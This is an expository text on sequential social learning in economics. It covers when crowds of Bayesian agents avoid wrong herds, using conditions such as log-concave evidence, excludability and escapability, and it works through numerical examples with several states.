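Unbounded signals show most clearly that monotone updating can fail without a cascade, because they rule cascades out. Smith and colleagues in effect let the maximum precision go to 1, and show that monotone updating fails if the minimum is above about 0.55. With a minimum of 0.7, a high action takes a public probability of 0.7 to odds of 13.2, but a public probability of 0.8 to odds of only 9.3, because some people with low signals choose high at 0.8 and none do at 0.7. The crowd still learns the state in the end.

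### Log-concave private evidence

Before anyone used the hazard ratio, Smith and Sørensen had ruled out cascades with a condition on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of an agent's private evidence. Smith and colleagues, who develop the condition fully, require this logarithm to have a strictly log-concave density, with no gaps or lumps of probability. If the condition holds in one state, it holds in the other, because the logarithms of the two densities differ by a linear function.

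Log-concavity plays the same role here as it does for location-shift signals, because an agent's log posterior odds are the log public odds, which are a known starting point, plus log L(s), which is noise. If the noise is log-concave, raising the starting point shifts the distribution of posteriors upwards in the likelihood-ratio order. The shift remains when an observer learns only that the posterior fell within some interval, which is exactly what an action reveals. The public odds after the action are the average of the posterior odds in that interval, weighted by their probabilities in the low state, so they also rise with the starting point.

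Smith and colleagues also prove the converse. If a better history always leaves a higher belief after the same action, whatever intervals of beliefs the actions correspond to, then the private evidence must be log-concave. The condition therefore covers any number of actions, including middle ones that reveal a range with both a lower and an upper end. The conditions on the hazard and failure ratios concern only signals above or below a single cut-off, so they are weaker, but they suffice when there are two actions. Herrera and Hörner think their condition is also easier to check.

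The linear densities satisfy log-concavity. The example with the falling hazard ratio violates it because its likelihood ratio is almost flat near the lowest signal, so many signals there carry nearly the weakest possible evidence. Excluding them all at once has much the same effect as excluding one discrete signal.

The condition can hold even when private beliefs cluster at the extremes. *Moral Inversion* (2026) considers private beliefs p between 1/8 and 7/8 whose density, from even prior odds, is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(−5/4). This density is U-shaped, yet the log odds are log-concave. The paper's own model instead has a single-peaked density of private beliefs, and learning again ends at the boundary. Neither log-concavity nor a single peak implies the other. A narrow bell curve around 1/2, cut off at 1/16 and 15/16, has a single peak but fails log-concavity because its tails are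 too thick in log odds.

### When nobody sees the refusals

Often people can see who invested but not who considered it and declined. In Herrera and Hörner's *Biased Social Learning* (2012), agents arrive at random times and others see only those who invest. A long period without investment is then only weak evidence against investing, since perhaps nobody arrived. As in the standard model, agents are sure to learn the state only if signals are unbounded.

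Hiding refusals makes it less likely in both states that nobody ever invests if the hazard ratio is increasing, and more likely if it is decreasing. With the exponential signals above and even prior odds, the chance is the same whether or not refusals are visible. In the low state, the odds on high start at 1 and are 2 after the first investment, whenever it comes, so the probability of any investment must be 1/2 in both cases. Although hiding refusals makes investment more likely when the hazard ratio is increasing, Herrera and Hörner find that it lowers welfare, at least when there is only one opportunity to take.

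### Would a planner ever let learning stop?

Smith and colleagues also ask what a planner would do if the planner counted later agents' payoffs, discounted by how far off they are. In the professor and student example, a selfish professor ignores the signal whenever the probability that high-brow work is in fashion is 1/3 or less. A professor who cares only about the student ignores it at 1/5 or less. At 1/5 the odds are 1 to 4, and the best possible signal raises them to 1 to 2, where the student's own signal starts to matter. Below 1/5, even the professor's best signal couldn't change the student's choice.

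The same holds in an infinite line of agents with bounded signals. The more weight the planner gives to the future, the smaller the range of beliefs at which learning stops, but the range never vanishes as long as the future is discounted. The probability of a wrong herd goes to zero as discounting goes to zero. When private evidence is log-concave, the planner wants agents to require a stronger belief before taking the high action as the public becomes more convinced of the high state. With two actions, selfish agents will comply if the planner pays them more when the next person copies them, which Smith and colleagues compare to rewarding academics for citations.

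## With more than two states, how can the crowd still find the right action?

With two states and finitely many actions, a crowd is sure to learn only if, for each state, some signals can make an agent almost certain of it. Normal signals can do this, so the crowd in the two-state normal example eventually found the right action, though slowly. If there is a third state between the other two, normal signals cannot make an agent almost certain of the middle one. The same is true of any other family with the MLRP, provided that no signal rules out any state.

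### No signal can single out a middle state

Let the states be 1, 2 and 3, and let s₀ be any signal. Under the MLRP, the ratio f(s|3)/f(s|2) never falls as s rises, so at every signal above s₀ it is at least as large as at s₀. The ratio f(s|1)/f(s|2) never rises, so at every signal below s₀ it is at least as large as at s₀. So at every signal, at least one of the two ratios is no smaller than a fixed positive number, the smaller of their values at s₀.

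If the public belief gives all three states positive probability, the odds against state 2 therefore can't fall below a certain level, however extreme the signal. Kartik and colleagues point out that the same holds for any state between two others. With more than two states, private beliefs are unbounded only if each state has some signal that can make it almost certain, so the MLRP and unbounded beliefs are incompatible.

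The proof requires every signal to be possible in every state. If the noise were uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, the signals would have the weak MLRP, but a signal of 2 could come only from state 2.

For normal signals with standard deviation 1 and three equally likely states, the odds against state 2 after a signal s are

exp(1.5 − s) + exp(s − 2.5).

The first term is the weight of state 1 relative to state 2, and the second is the weight of state 3 relative to state 2. A higher signal lowers the first and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at s = 2, where it equals 2 × exp(−0.5), or 1.21, so the probability of state 2 never exceeds 1/2.21, or 0.452. A signal of 5 almost rules out state 1, but it leaves state 2 with a probability of only 0.08 because the signal is more likely in state 3.

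### Same signals, different payoffs

Whether this ceiling matters depends on which actions people are choosing between. Kartik and colleagues show this with two versions of a choice between actions a1 and a2. The payoff of a2 is the same in both versions.

| Payoff | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2, both versions | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| a1, first version | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| a1, second version | 0 | −1 | −4 |

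In the first version, a1 is best in states 1 and 3 and a2 is best in state 2. An agent who gives state 2 probability p expects −(1 − p) from a2, so a2 beats a1 only if p is above 1/2. The three states start out equally likely, and no single signal raises p above 0.452. The first agent therefore takes a1 whatever the signal, so the second agent learns nothing from that choice and also takes a1. The same is true of every later agent, so in state 2 everyone takes the wrong action forever. Pooled signals could reveal state 2, since two signals averaging 2 would raise p to 0.58 and ten averaging 2 would raise it to 0.99.

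In the second version, the payoff from action i is minus the square of the distance between i and the state. Moving from a1 to a2 changes the payoff by −1, 1 and 3 in states 1, 2 and 3, so preferences are single-crossing. The first agent chooses a2 after any signal above 0.99. The probability of such a signal is 0.50 in state 1, 0.84 in state 2 and 0.98 in state 3.

Suppose the state is 2, but earlier actions have misled the public into giving states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025. An agent now needs a signal above 3.19 to choose a2, and 12 percent of agents in state 2 get one. No signal could raise the probability of state 2 above 0.12. An agent with a signal of exactly 3.19 gives the three states probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. This agent is about to switch to a2 mainly because the state might be 3, in which case the loss from a1 would be four times the loss from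 a2. Agents who switch therefore choose the right action mostly because of a state that isn't the true one, but their choice still moves the public away from state 1.

The same happens at any public belief that leaves state 1 and at least one other state possible. Someone with a high enough signal chooses a2 and someone with a low enough signal chooses a1, so no such belief is stationary.

### When every resting point is a good one

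Kartik and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. A belief settles the action if one action is best in every state to which the belief gives positive probability (they call this adequate knowledge). They prove that learning is adequate from every prior if and only if every stationary belief settles the action.

The crowd can fail to find the right action if some stationary belief doesn't settle which action is best. Suppose the prior is such a belief. Everyone then takes the same action whatever their signal, even though another action is better in a state that might be the true one.

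The other direction also has a short proof if everyone sees all earlier actions. In that case, the public belief converges to a stationary belief, by the martingale argument. If every stationary belief leaves no doubt about which action is best, then in the limit agents choose as well as they would if they knew the state.

In the first version of the example, the belief that gives each state probability 1/3 is stationary and doesn't settle the action, so the test fails. In the second version, the only stationary beliefs are those that give state 1 probability 0 or 1, and they all settle the action. The crowd may never find out whether the state is 2 or 3, since a2 is best in both and a herd on a2 reveals little about which it is.

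### Driving out a wrong action

Finding all the stationary beliefs can be tedious, so Kartik and colleagues look for a condition that one can check directly on the signals and payoffs. They start from distinguishability. One set of states is distinguishable from another if, whenever an agent puts positive probability on the first set and the rest on the second, some signals bring the probability of the first set arbitrarily close to 1. With finitely many states, this means that for each state in the first set, there are signals that are arbitrarily more probable in that state than in every state of the second set at once.

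With normal signals, a high signal distinguishes state 2 from state 1 and a low signal distinguishes it from state 3, but no signal distinguishes it from both at once.

Excludability requires that, for any two actions, the set of states in which the first is strictly better be distinguishable from the set in which the second is strictly better, and vice versa. In the second version of the example, these sets are {1} and {2, 3}, and low and high signals separate them. In the first version, they are {2} and {1, 3}, and the condition fails.

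Excludability guarantees adequate learning. Suppose there are finitely many states and a belief doesn't settle the action, and let a be an action that is best at that belief. In some possible state, another action, b, is strictly better. Under excludability, some signals make the states favouring b arbitrarily likely relative to those favouring a, while states in which the two tie don't affect the comparison. After a strong enough signal, the agent prefers b to a. No action is therefore chosen after every signal, so the belief isn't stationary.

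The agent in this argument drops a but might not take b, because a third action may look better. The crowd can therefore leave a wrong action even when no individual could find the right one. With two states and finitely many actions, the ability to leave a wrong action and the ability to find the right one are both equivalent to unbounded beliefs, so this distinction disappears.

#### A crowd that has to zigzag

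Kartik and colleagues simulate a case in which nobody can take the right action at first. The case has three states and three actions, and signals are normally distributed around the state with a standard deviation of 1.2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of action 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Payoff of action 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Payoff of action 3 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Prior probability | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

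The true state is 2. Action 2 has a low payoff even when it is right, so an agent takes it only if state 2 has a probability of at least 0.64. No signal can make the first agent that confident, so it chooses action 1 after a signal below 1.67 and action 3 after a higher one. In the simulations, agents switch back and forth between actions 1 and 3 until the public belief reaches a region where some signals lead to action 2, and the crowd eventually settles on action 2.

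A single number tracks the approach to that region:

M = P(2)² / [P(1) × P(3)].

With these signals, f(s|2)² equals exp(1/1.44), or about 2.003, times f(s|1) × f(s|3), so every private signal multiplies M by that factor. The signal's value determines only how the remaining probability divides between states 1 and 3. Given the payoffs, an agent can take action 2 only if M is above 12.25 after the signal, which means above about 6.1 before it. At the prior, M is 0.052.

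Every action raises M. The probability that a normal signal falls below a given cut-off is a log-concave function of the state, so the square of its value in state 2 exceeds the product of its values in states 1 and 3. The same is true for signals above the cut-off. The first action raises M to 0.084 if it is action 1 and to 0.077 if it is action 3, while the probability of state 2 rises to 0.108 after action 1 and falls to 0.095 after action 3. But many different signals lead to the same action, so an action raises M by a smaller factor than a single signal does. M must grow by a factor of nearly 118 to get from 0.052 to 6.1, so at least seven people must choose wrongly before anyone can choose the right action.

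When the state is 2, the crowd would fail to find the right action if it locked into action 1 or action 3. Excludability prevents this, because some later agent will receive a signal high enough to abandon action 1, or low enough to abandon action 3.

#### Is excludability necessary?

The condition is necessary for learning from every menu of actions. Suppose it fails for some pair of actions, and people can choose only between those two. Then, for at least some ways of spreading belief within the set of states favouring each action, signals can raise the odds of the states that favour one of the actions by at most a fixed factor. If the public belief starts those odds low enough, everyone takes the other action forever.

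Learning can succeed without excludability for one particular menu of actions. The forecaster from an earlier section, who could name any probability between 0 and 1, learns from a line of similar forecasters even if everyone's signals are weak. Excludability fails here because no agent's own signal can make them nearly certain of either state. If these forecasters had to choose from a finite list of two or more probabilities, they would stop learning.

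### Learning for all payoffs, or for some

To guarantee learning whatever people's payoffs are, signals must satisfy excludability for every possible payoff function. This is equivalent to unbounded beliefs, because there could always be a pair of actions where one is better in a single state and the other is better in all the rest. Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *A General Analysis of Sequential Social Learning*, had already proved that when everyone sees all earlier actions, learning occurs for every payoff function if and only if signals are "totally unbounded". This means that single signals can bring the probability of any event arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Kartik and colleagues extend the result to people who see only some of their predecessors.

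This theorem implies that for any signals with the MLRP and more than two states, some payoffs keep the crowd from finding the right action. But Arieli and Mueller-Frank also found an exception. If there are finitely many states and actions, and people earn 1 for matching the state and 0 otherwise, the crowd learns if and only if signals are pairwise unbounded. This condition, pairwise distinguishability, requires that each state be distinguishable from each other state, taken one at a time.

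Excludability explains the exception. With these payoffs, action 2 beats action 3 only in state 2, and action 3 beats action 2 only in state 3. Choosing between any two actions therefore requires telling apart only two states, which normal signals can do. The three-action example used earlier for cut-off rules has these payoffs, so its crowd learns the state, even when it is state 2.

### What the property adds

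Many decisions have more complicated payoffs but still involve single-crossing preferences. For these, Kartik and colleagues define directionally unbounded beliefs, a condition related to one that Milgrom used in a 1979 study of auctions. Each state must be distinguishable from the set of all lower states, and also from the set of all higher states. This means that for any state, some signals make an agent almost certain that the truth is at least that high, and some make the agent almost certain that it is at most that high, but no single signal has to do both.

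Single-crossing preferences and directionally unbounded beliefs together imply excludability. If the preference between two actions flips at most once, all the states that favour one action lie above all the states that favour the other. Directionally unbounded beliefs make each state in the upper group distinguishable from all the states below it, including the whole lower group. Each state in the lower group is likewise distinguishable from the whole upper group, so the crowd learns.

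Under the MLRP, the condition is equivalent to pairwise distinguishability, though it looks harder to check because a state has to be separated from many others at once. A state that is distinguishable from all lower states together is clearly distinguishable from each of them. For the converse, suppose there are finitely many states and every pair is distinguishable. Take a state w' and any lower state w. For any bound, some signals make f(s|w')/f(s|w) exceed it, and all higher signals do too because the ratio never falls as s rises. This gives a threshold for each lower state, and signals above the highest threshold are strong evidence for w' against all the lower states together. Very low signals separate w' from all the higher states in the same way. Kartik and colleagues extend the result to infinitely many states.

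This example shows what goes wrong without the MLRP. Suppose each agent receives one of two kinds of report, A or B, with equal probability. Both are normally distributed with variance 1 and the following means.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of an A report | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of a B report | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prior probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Every pair of states is distinguishable. A high A report separates state 3 from state 1, and a high B report separates state 3 from state 2, but no report does both. Suppose a low action yields a payoff of 1 in states 1 and 2, a high action yields 1 in state 3, and both yield 0 otherwise, so preferences are single-crossing. A very high A report rules out state 1 but leaves state 2 twice as likely as state 3. A very high B report rules out state 2 but leaves state 1 twice as likely as state 3. Nobody ever takes the high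 action, so everyone is wrong in state 3. If the same people had three actions, one matching each state, they would learn the state, by Arieli and Mueller-Frank's result for matching payoffs.

Under the MLRP, the same signals provide the strongest evidence for a high state against each lower state. An agent who has seen enough to dismiss the nearest lower state has also seen enough to dismiss those further down.

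The crowd can learn the right action for every payoff in a class only if every pair of states is distinguishable, provided there are finitely many actions and, for any two states, the class includes a decision in which those states call for different actions. When preferences are single-crossing and the MLRP holds, pairwise distinguishability is also sufficient.

#### The converse, and a trap with infinitely many states

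Directionally unbounded beliefs are also necessary for signals to guarantee learning for all single-crossing preferences. Suppose some state w* isn't distinguishable from the states below it. Let one action pay 1 below w* and 0 from w* upwards, and another pay the reverse. If the public belief gives w* a small enough probability compared with the lower states that the signals can't separate from it, everyone takes the first action even when the state is w*. Kartik and colleagues also note that, for any preferences that are not single-crossing, there is some menu of actions from which a crowd with normal signals fails to learn. The conditions on signals and preferences depend on each other much as they do in Athey's theorem about single decisions.

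With finitely many states, a simpler argument works. Extreme signals can make either the highest or the lowest possible state almost certain, so if those two states call for different actions, no action can be optimal after every signal. This argument can fail with infinitely many states because there may be no highest or lowest state, and Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the crowd never learns.

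Suppose the state can be any whole number, positive or negative, and signals are normal around it with standard deviation 1. Naming a number brings a loss equal to the square of the error, and there is also a safe action with a small fixed loss. The most likely number is 0, and the prior probability halves with each step away from it. For any number n, each neighbour is then at least half as likely as n under the prior. By the calculation that gave the ceiling of 0.452, the neighbours' combined odds against n are at least exp(−0.5), about 0.61, after any signal. No number ever has a probability above 0.622, so naming one has an expected loss of at least 0.377. If the safe action has a loss of 0.3, everyone takes it for ever, even though each state has its own best action. These preferences aren't single-crossing, because the safe action is better than naming n at every state except n.

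If the states ran only from −100 to 100, the crowd would eventually learn, because a high enough signal would make someone nearly certain that the state was 100, or the highest number still possible.

### Why the MLRP is not enough by itself

The MLRP fixes the direction in which evidence points, but it allows even the strongest evidence to be arbitrarily weak. Double exponential noise satisfies the weak MLRP, but its likelihood ratio is bounded for any two states, so no two states are distinguishable. The ratio never exceeds e (about 2.72) for states one unit apart, or e² (about 7.39) for states two units apart.

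In the earlier example, the loss from action i is the square of its distance from the state, and the public probabilities are 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025. An agent prefers a2 to a1 if the weight on state 2 plus three times the weight on state 3 exceeds the weight on state 1. Even with the most favourable signal possible, that sum is only 0.025 × 2.72 + 3 × 0.025 × 7.39 = 0.62, which is less than 0.95. Everyone therefore takes a1, even in state 3, where its loss is 4 and the loss from a2 is 1. With normal signals and the same public probabilities, 42 percent of agents in state 3 would immediately choose an action other than a1.

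The strict MLRP doesn't help either. Logistic noise has it, but the likelihood ratio between two states one unit apart still levels off at e. Whether the ratio levels off depends on how fast the tails of the noise thin out, and the logistic and double exponential densities both eventually shrink at a constant percentage rate.

Learning that fails in principle can still come close in practice. In a supplement, Kartik and colleagues consider double exponential noise with a scale b, so that the density is proportional to exp(−|s − w|/b), three states one unit apart, and any single-crossing preferences. They prove that agents' expected payoffs eventually come within

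6ū × exp(−1/(2b))

of what they would get if they knew the state, where ū is the largest size a payoff can have. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and b = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.04. For b = 0.2 the bound is 0.49, and for b = 1 it is 3.6, which is larger than any possible loss and so excludes nothing. The bound is therefore useful only if the typical error in a signal is around a tenth of the gap between states.

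### Crowds in which people see only some of the others

The test based on stationary beliefs also applies when people see only some of their predecessors. The only requirement on the network is that newcomers keep seeing recent predecessors, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' two-state theorem.

The proof can't rely on beliefs settling, because in some networks they never do. Kartik and colleagues describe one with two equally likely states and signals that match the state with some fixed probability, say 2/3. Agents 1 and 2 see nobody. Each later odd-numbered agent sees only the previous odd-numbered agent and copies it when indifferent, so all of them repeat agent 1's action. Each even-numbered agent from the fourth on sees agent 2 and the odd-numbered agent just before. If agents 1 and 2 chose different actions, the two observations cancel out. Each of these even-numbered agents is then left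 with even odds, so infinitely many agents follow their own signals.

An even-numbered agent effectively has three independent signals and is right with probability 20/27, while the odd-numbered agents stay at 2/3. Other agents don't benefit from this improvement because nobody sees what the even-numbered agents do.

Kartik and colleagues therefore set a lower bound on payoffs, as earlier authors had done with two states. Their benchmark, cascade utility, is the lowest expected payoff an agent could get if every belief the agent might hold were stationary and those beliefs averaged to the prior. They prove that, for any payoffs and signals, agents' expected payoffs eventually reach at least this level or come arbitrarily close to it. If every stationary belief leaves no doubt about the right action, cascade utility equals the payoff from knowing the state, so the general theorem on adequate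 learning follows.

The proof extends the improvement principle, under which an agent who copies the most recent person they see and then uses their own signal gains unless their beliefs are stationary. The expected gain depends on the whole distribution of beliefs that the observed actions might produce. When that distribution is not close to one made up of stationary beliefs, the expected gain is positive, and it has a positive minimum because it varies continuously over a compact set of distributions. The lowest payoff in each successive generation of agents therefore rises by at least a fixed amount until it is close to cascade utility, which takes finitely many generations because payoffs are bounded. The two-state, two-action proofs instead found the size of the gain from a monotone relation between the error of the person copied and the error of the follower, as in the e(1 − e) example,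 but that relation doesn't carry over to many states and actions.

Two-state examples with even prior odds and a payoff of 1 for matching the state give an idea of how tight the guarantee is.

| Signals and actions | Stationary probabilities of the high state | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff if everyone sees all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 2/3 | up to 1/3, or from 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
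| The same, plus a safe action that pays 0.6 | up to 1/4, or from 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Right with probability 3/4 | up to 1/4, or from 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Linear densities s + 1/2 and 3/2 − s | up to 1/4, or from 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last row meets the guarantee exactly because beliefs there approach the boundary without crossing it. In the first row, the crowd gets no more than the guaranteed 2/3 if each person sees only the previous action.

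The safe action in the second row raises the guarantee because it lets others see an agent's doubt. At public odds of 2 to 1, an agent with a low signal takes the safe action instead of following the crowd. Lobel and Sadler's earlier standard for networks is the payoff of an imaginary agent who receives only the strongest signals, and it is 2/3 in both rows. Kartik and colleagues show that cascade utility is never below that standard, and Lobel and Sadler had noted that the two are equal when there are two states and two actions.

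Their results also cover people who see actions without knowing who took them, as long as a person picked at random from those an agent sees is rarely one of the earliest. If the network consists of finitely many chains in which each person sees the one before, as when everyone sees the last few people, the public part of each agent's belief does approach the stationary beliefs.

### States with several dimensions

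When a policy has to be right on both taxes and spending, neither states nor signals can be ranked from low to high. Kartik and colleagues replace the ranking with directions. Preferences are intermediate, a term from Grandmont's 1978 work on majority voting, if for any two actions a straight line separates the states that favour one from the states that favour the other. In more than two dimensions, the line becomes a flat surface. If people want the policy closest to an unknown ideal point, the line runs midway between the two policies.

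Suppose the ideal policy is one of nine equally likely points on a three-by-three grid with unit spacing, and each signal equals that point plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. After a single signal, the probability of the central point is at most 0.452², or 0.204. Only the four corners can become nearly certain after one signal, because each of the other five points lies midway between two others.

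The crowd learns all the same. Take any dividing line, let h be the direction at right angles to it, and let w₁ be a state on the side that h points towards. For a state w and a signal s, the likelihood ratio of w to w₁ is

exp[s · (w − w₁) − (|w|² − |w₁|²)/2].

If the signal is s = t × h for a large number t, the first term is t × h · (w − w₁). This is negative for every w on the other side of the line, so the ratio goes to zero as t grows. Extreme signals in the direction h therefore distinguish w₁ from every state across the line, which is all that excludability requires. If the noise is correlated across coordinates, the same argument works with signals in a tilted direction.

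Kartik and colleagues prove this for any noise whose density is uniformly continuous and eventually falls below exp(−|s|^p) for some p greater than 1. Learning then occurs for all intermediate preferences. Learning fails for double exponential noise, where p equals 1. If there are finitely many actions and the tails are even heavier, with a density that eventually stays above exp(−|s|^p) for some p below 1, learning fails for all intermediate preferences except trivial ones under which a single action is best in every state.

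## When does the starting belief decide whether the crowd learns?

The tests in the previous section establish whether a crowd finds the right action from every prior. If a test fails, the crowd may still learn from some priors. With two states and finitely many actions, it learns only from priors that exclude a state. If a wrong herd can start from one prior that excludes neither state, it can start from all such priors, and the prior affects only how likely it is. Chen shows that with three states, the same signals and payoffs can guarantee learning from one prior but allow a wrong herd from another, even when both priors give every state positive probability.

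### A trap that almost every crowd avoids

In Chen's example, action a1 earns 1 in states 1 and 3 and loses 1 in state 2, while action a2 earns 0 in every state. An agent therefore prefers a1 unless state 2 is more likely than not. The signal s has these densities:

| Signal | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s below 0 | ½ (−s) exp(s) | ½ exp(s) | ½ exp(s) |
| s above 0 | ½ exp(−s) | ½ exp(−s) | ½ s exp(−s) |

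A very low signal is strong evidence for state 1, and a very high one is strong evidence for state 3. A signal just below zero nearly rules out state 1 but doesn't change the odds between states 2 and 3. A signal just above zero nearly rules out state 3 but doesn't change the odds between states 1 and 2. These signals lack the MLRP because the likelihood ratio of state 3 to state 2 is 1 at every negative signal, drops almost to 0 just above zero, and then rises without limit.

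Every state is distinguishable from every other, but state 2 is not distinguishable from states 1 and 3 together. This is because the likelihood ratios of state 1 to state 2 and of state 3 to state 2 add up to 1 + |s|, which is never below 1.

Let x be the public odds of state 1 against state 2, and y the public odds of state 3 against state 2. An agent takes a1 after a negative signal s if x|s| + y is at least 1, and after a positive signal s if x + ys is at least 1. If x and y are both at least 1, meaning that state 2 is no more likely than either of the others, the agent takes a1 whatever the signal, so the public belief does not change. Such beliefs make up a third of the area of all possible beliefs. A crowd that starts with one of them takes a1 forever and is wrong if the state is 2.

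A crowd that starts outside this region can't enter it in a finite number of actions. If x and y are both below 1, then after an a1 their new values add up to 1 plus a weighted average of the old ones. This sum is less than 2, so they can't both reach 1. If x is at least 1 and y is below 1, only signals just below zero lead to a2. Those signals are equally probable in states 2 and 3, so seeing a1 leaves y unchanged. The same holds with x and y swapped. After an a2, the overturning principle implies that a2 is best at the new public belief, so x + y is at most 1.

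The belief can still approach the region without entering it. Here are the public probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 during an unbroken run of a1 from two priors:

| a1 choices in a row | Starting from (4, 7, 3)/14 | Starting from (3, 8, 3)/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29, 0.50, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.57, 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.34, 0.40, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.42, 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
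| 100 | 0.89, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

If the starting belief is (3, 8, 3)/14, x and y both start at 3/8 and stay equal. Each time an agent chooses a1, their distance from 1 halves, so the belief approaches (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). That belief is stationary, and the best action is still uncertain there. If the state is 2, the chance that the next agent breaks the run of a1 also roughly halves each time, so the run may well last forever.

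The signals are symmetric between states 1 and 3, so x and y stay equal after any sequence of actions, and they can settle only at 0 or 1. By the martingale argument, if the state is 2, their expected limit equals their starting value of 3/8. So the crowd herds wrongly on a1 with probability 3/8 and learns that the state is 2 with probability 5/8.

With the starting belief (4, 7, 3)/14, x is slightly larger than y, and the gap grows. After two choices of a1, x has passed 1 and y has stopped at 0.72. Each further a1 is evidence for state 1 over state 2, because the signals that would have led to a2 are rarer in state 1. So x grows without limit while y stays at 0.72, and the crowd becomes certain of state 1. If the state is actually 2 or 3, the chance that the next agent takes a2 falls only about as fast as 1/n after n people. These chances have an infinite sum, so someone is sure to break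 the run of a1.

A crowd that starts outside the region can therefore herd wrongly only if x exactly equals y at some point and everyone takes a1 from then on. For any finite history, the priors that lead to exact equality form a set with zero area. There are only countably many finite histories, so all these priors together have zero area. From every other prior outside the region, the crowd learns the right action with probability 1.

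### The conjecture that fails

In a working version of their paper, Kartik and colleagues conjectured that some choices between two actions can end in a wrong herd from every prior that excludes no state. They expected this whenever the states favouring one action aren't distinguishable from the states favouring the other. Chen's example meets this condition, but almost every prior outside the stationary region leads to learning.

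They had derived this from a conjecture about infinite histories. If the crowd learns from some prior that excludes no state, they expected some infinite sequence of actions to have positive probability in all the states favouring a1. They reasoned that a crowd that only needs to know which action is best needn't always find out which of those states is the true one. In Chen's example, however, the crowd has to learn whether the state is 1 or 3, although the payoffs in those states are identical. If some infinite sequence had positive probability in both states, both would keep positive probability in the limit. If the crowd learned, the probability of state 2 would go to zero, so x and y would both pass 1 at some finite date, which is impossible.

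With two states, an inconclusive public announcement can change the probability of a wrong herd but can't make one impossible. In this example, however, if an announcement moves the public belief out of the stationary region, the crowd is certain to learn for almost every belief the announcement could produce.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the signals. Chen perturbs them so that state 3 is 1 + ε times as probable as state 2 at negative signals, with the mirror-image change for state 1, and no density changes by more than the proportion |ε|. If ε is positive, the outcome is the same as before. If ε is negative, however close to zero, a wrong herd can start from every prior that excludes no state. In that case, the signals that would lead an agent to a2 when x is above 1 favour state 2 over state 3, so seeing a1 instead of a2 pushes y up towards the stationary region. The region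 hardly changes, so its size and shape don't determine whether crowds end up there.

### Evidence against an action

To find out when the prior matters, Chen defines a condition called escapability. With finitely many states and actions, it requires that for every action a, the set of states in which some other action is better be distinguishable from the set in which a is strictly best. So whatever action the crowd favours, some signals are arbitrarily strong evidence that it is wrong. Pairwise escapability is weaker, requiring only that each state in the first set be distinguishable from each state in the second. In the example, pairwise escapability holds but escapability fails, because state 2 can't be distinguished from states 1 and 3 together.

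If escapability fails for some action, then under some priors everyone takes that action, including in the states where it is wrong. The reason is the same as when excludability fails in a choice between two actions.

If pairwise escapability fails, a wrong herd can start from every prior that excludes no state. Suppose a is strictly best in state w' but not in state w, and no signal is more than C times as probable in w as in w'. Suppose also that the crowd's belief settles on a as the right action while w' keeps positive probability. By the overturning principle, everyone takes a from some point on, so people's chances of choosing another action must have a finite sum in w'. Each of those chances is at most C times as large in w, so their sum is finite there too. The long run of a is then only finite evidence against w, and w keeps positive probability. But another action is better in w,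 which contradicts the assumption that the belief settles on a.

So a crowd that ends up with the right action must have ruled out w'. It can't always rule out w', because the public probability of w' is a martingale, and the average of its limit equals its positive starting value. With positive probability, the belief ends up at a stationary point that doesn't settle which action is right. Chen's proof doesn't require a cascade to begin at any finite date, and it works even when no stationary belief gives every state positive probability.

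With two states, each set in the definition contains at most one state, so escapability and pairwise escapability are equivalent and the prior doesn't matter.

Escapability doesn't guarantee learning in general, because evidence against an action may be divided among several alternatives, none of which beats it. An example from the previous section, in which agents could name a whole number or take a safe action, satisfies escapability, yet everyone takes the safe action forever. An extreme enough signal is strong evidence against any particular number, and escapability places no restriction on the safe action because it is never strictly best. Excludability, the sufficient condition in the previous section, implies escapability and fails in this example.

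### Why the MLRP makes the prior irrelevant

Chen's main positive result assumes that preferences satisfy interval optimality, meaning that an action that is best in two states is also best in every state between them. If each state has one best action, single-crossing preferences satisfy this condition, but so do some others. Suppose there are finitely many actions, each state has one best action, interval optimality holds, and signals have the MLRP. The crowd then learns from every prior if pairwise escapability holds. If pairwise escapability fails, a wrong herd can start from every prior that excludes no state.

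The second half follows from the argument above. For the first half, it is enough to show that every stationary belief determines the action, because the public belief always converges to a stationary one.

Take any belief that doesn't settle the action. The states it allows call for at least two different actions, and by interval optimality each of these actions is best on its own stretch of states. There are finitely many stretches, so one is the lowest and another the highest. Let w⁻ be a possible state in the lowest stretch, and let a⁻ be the action that is best there. Every possible state w that calls for a different action lies above w⁻. After a signal s, the odds of these other states against w⁻ are

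Σ [P(w) / P(w⁻)] × [f(s|w) / f(s|w⁻)],

where the sum runs over all of them.

By pairwise escapability, w⁻ is distinguishable from each such w, so some signals bring the ratio f(s|w)/f(s|w⁻) arbitrarily close to zero. By the MLRP, the ratio never falls as s rises, so it is close to zero at the lowest signals. If there are finitely many states, the whole sum goes to zero as s falls. If there are infinitely many, the MLRP also keeps each ratio from rising above its value at some fixed signal as s falls, which gives the same limit. After a low enough signal, a⁻ is therefore the only best action. By the same argument at the other end, a high enough signal leads to the action that is best in the highest stretch. The agent's choice depends on the signal, so the belief isn't stationary.

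Without the MLRP, there may be no signal that favours w⁻ over all its rivals at once, as with the A and B reports in the previous section. Interval optimality guarantees that the lowest and highest possible states call for different actions. In Chen's three-state example, both call for a1, so extreme signals in either direction lead to that action.

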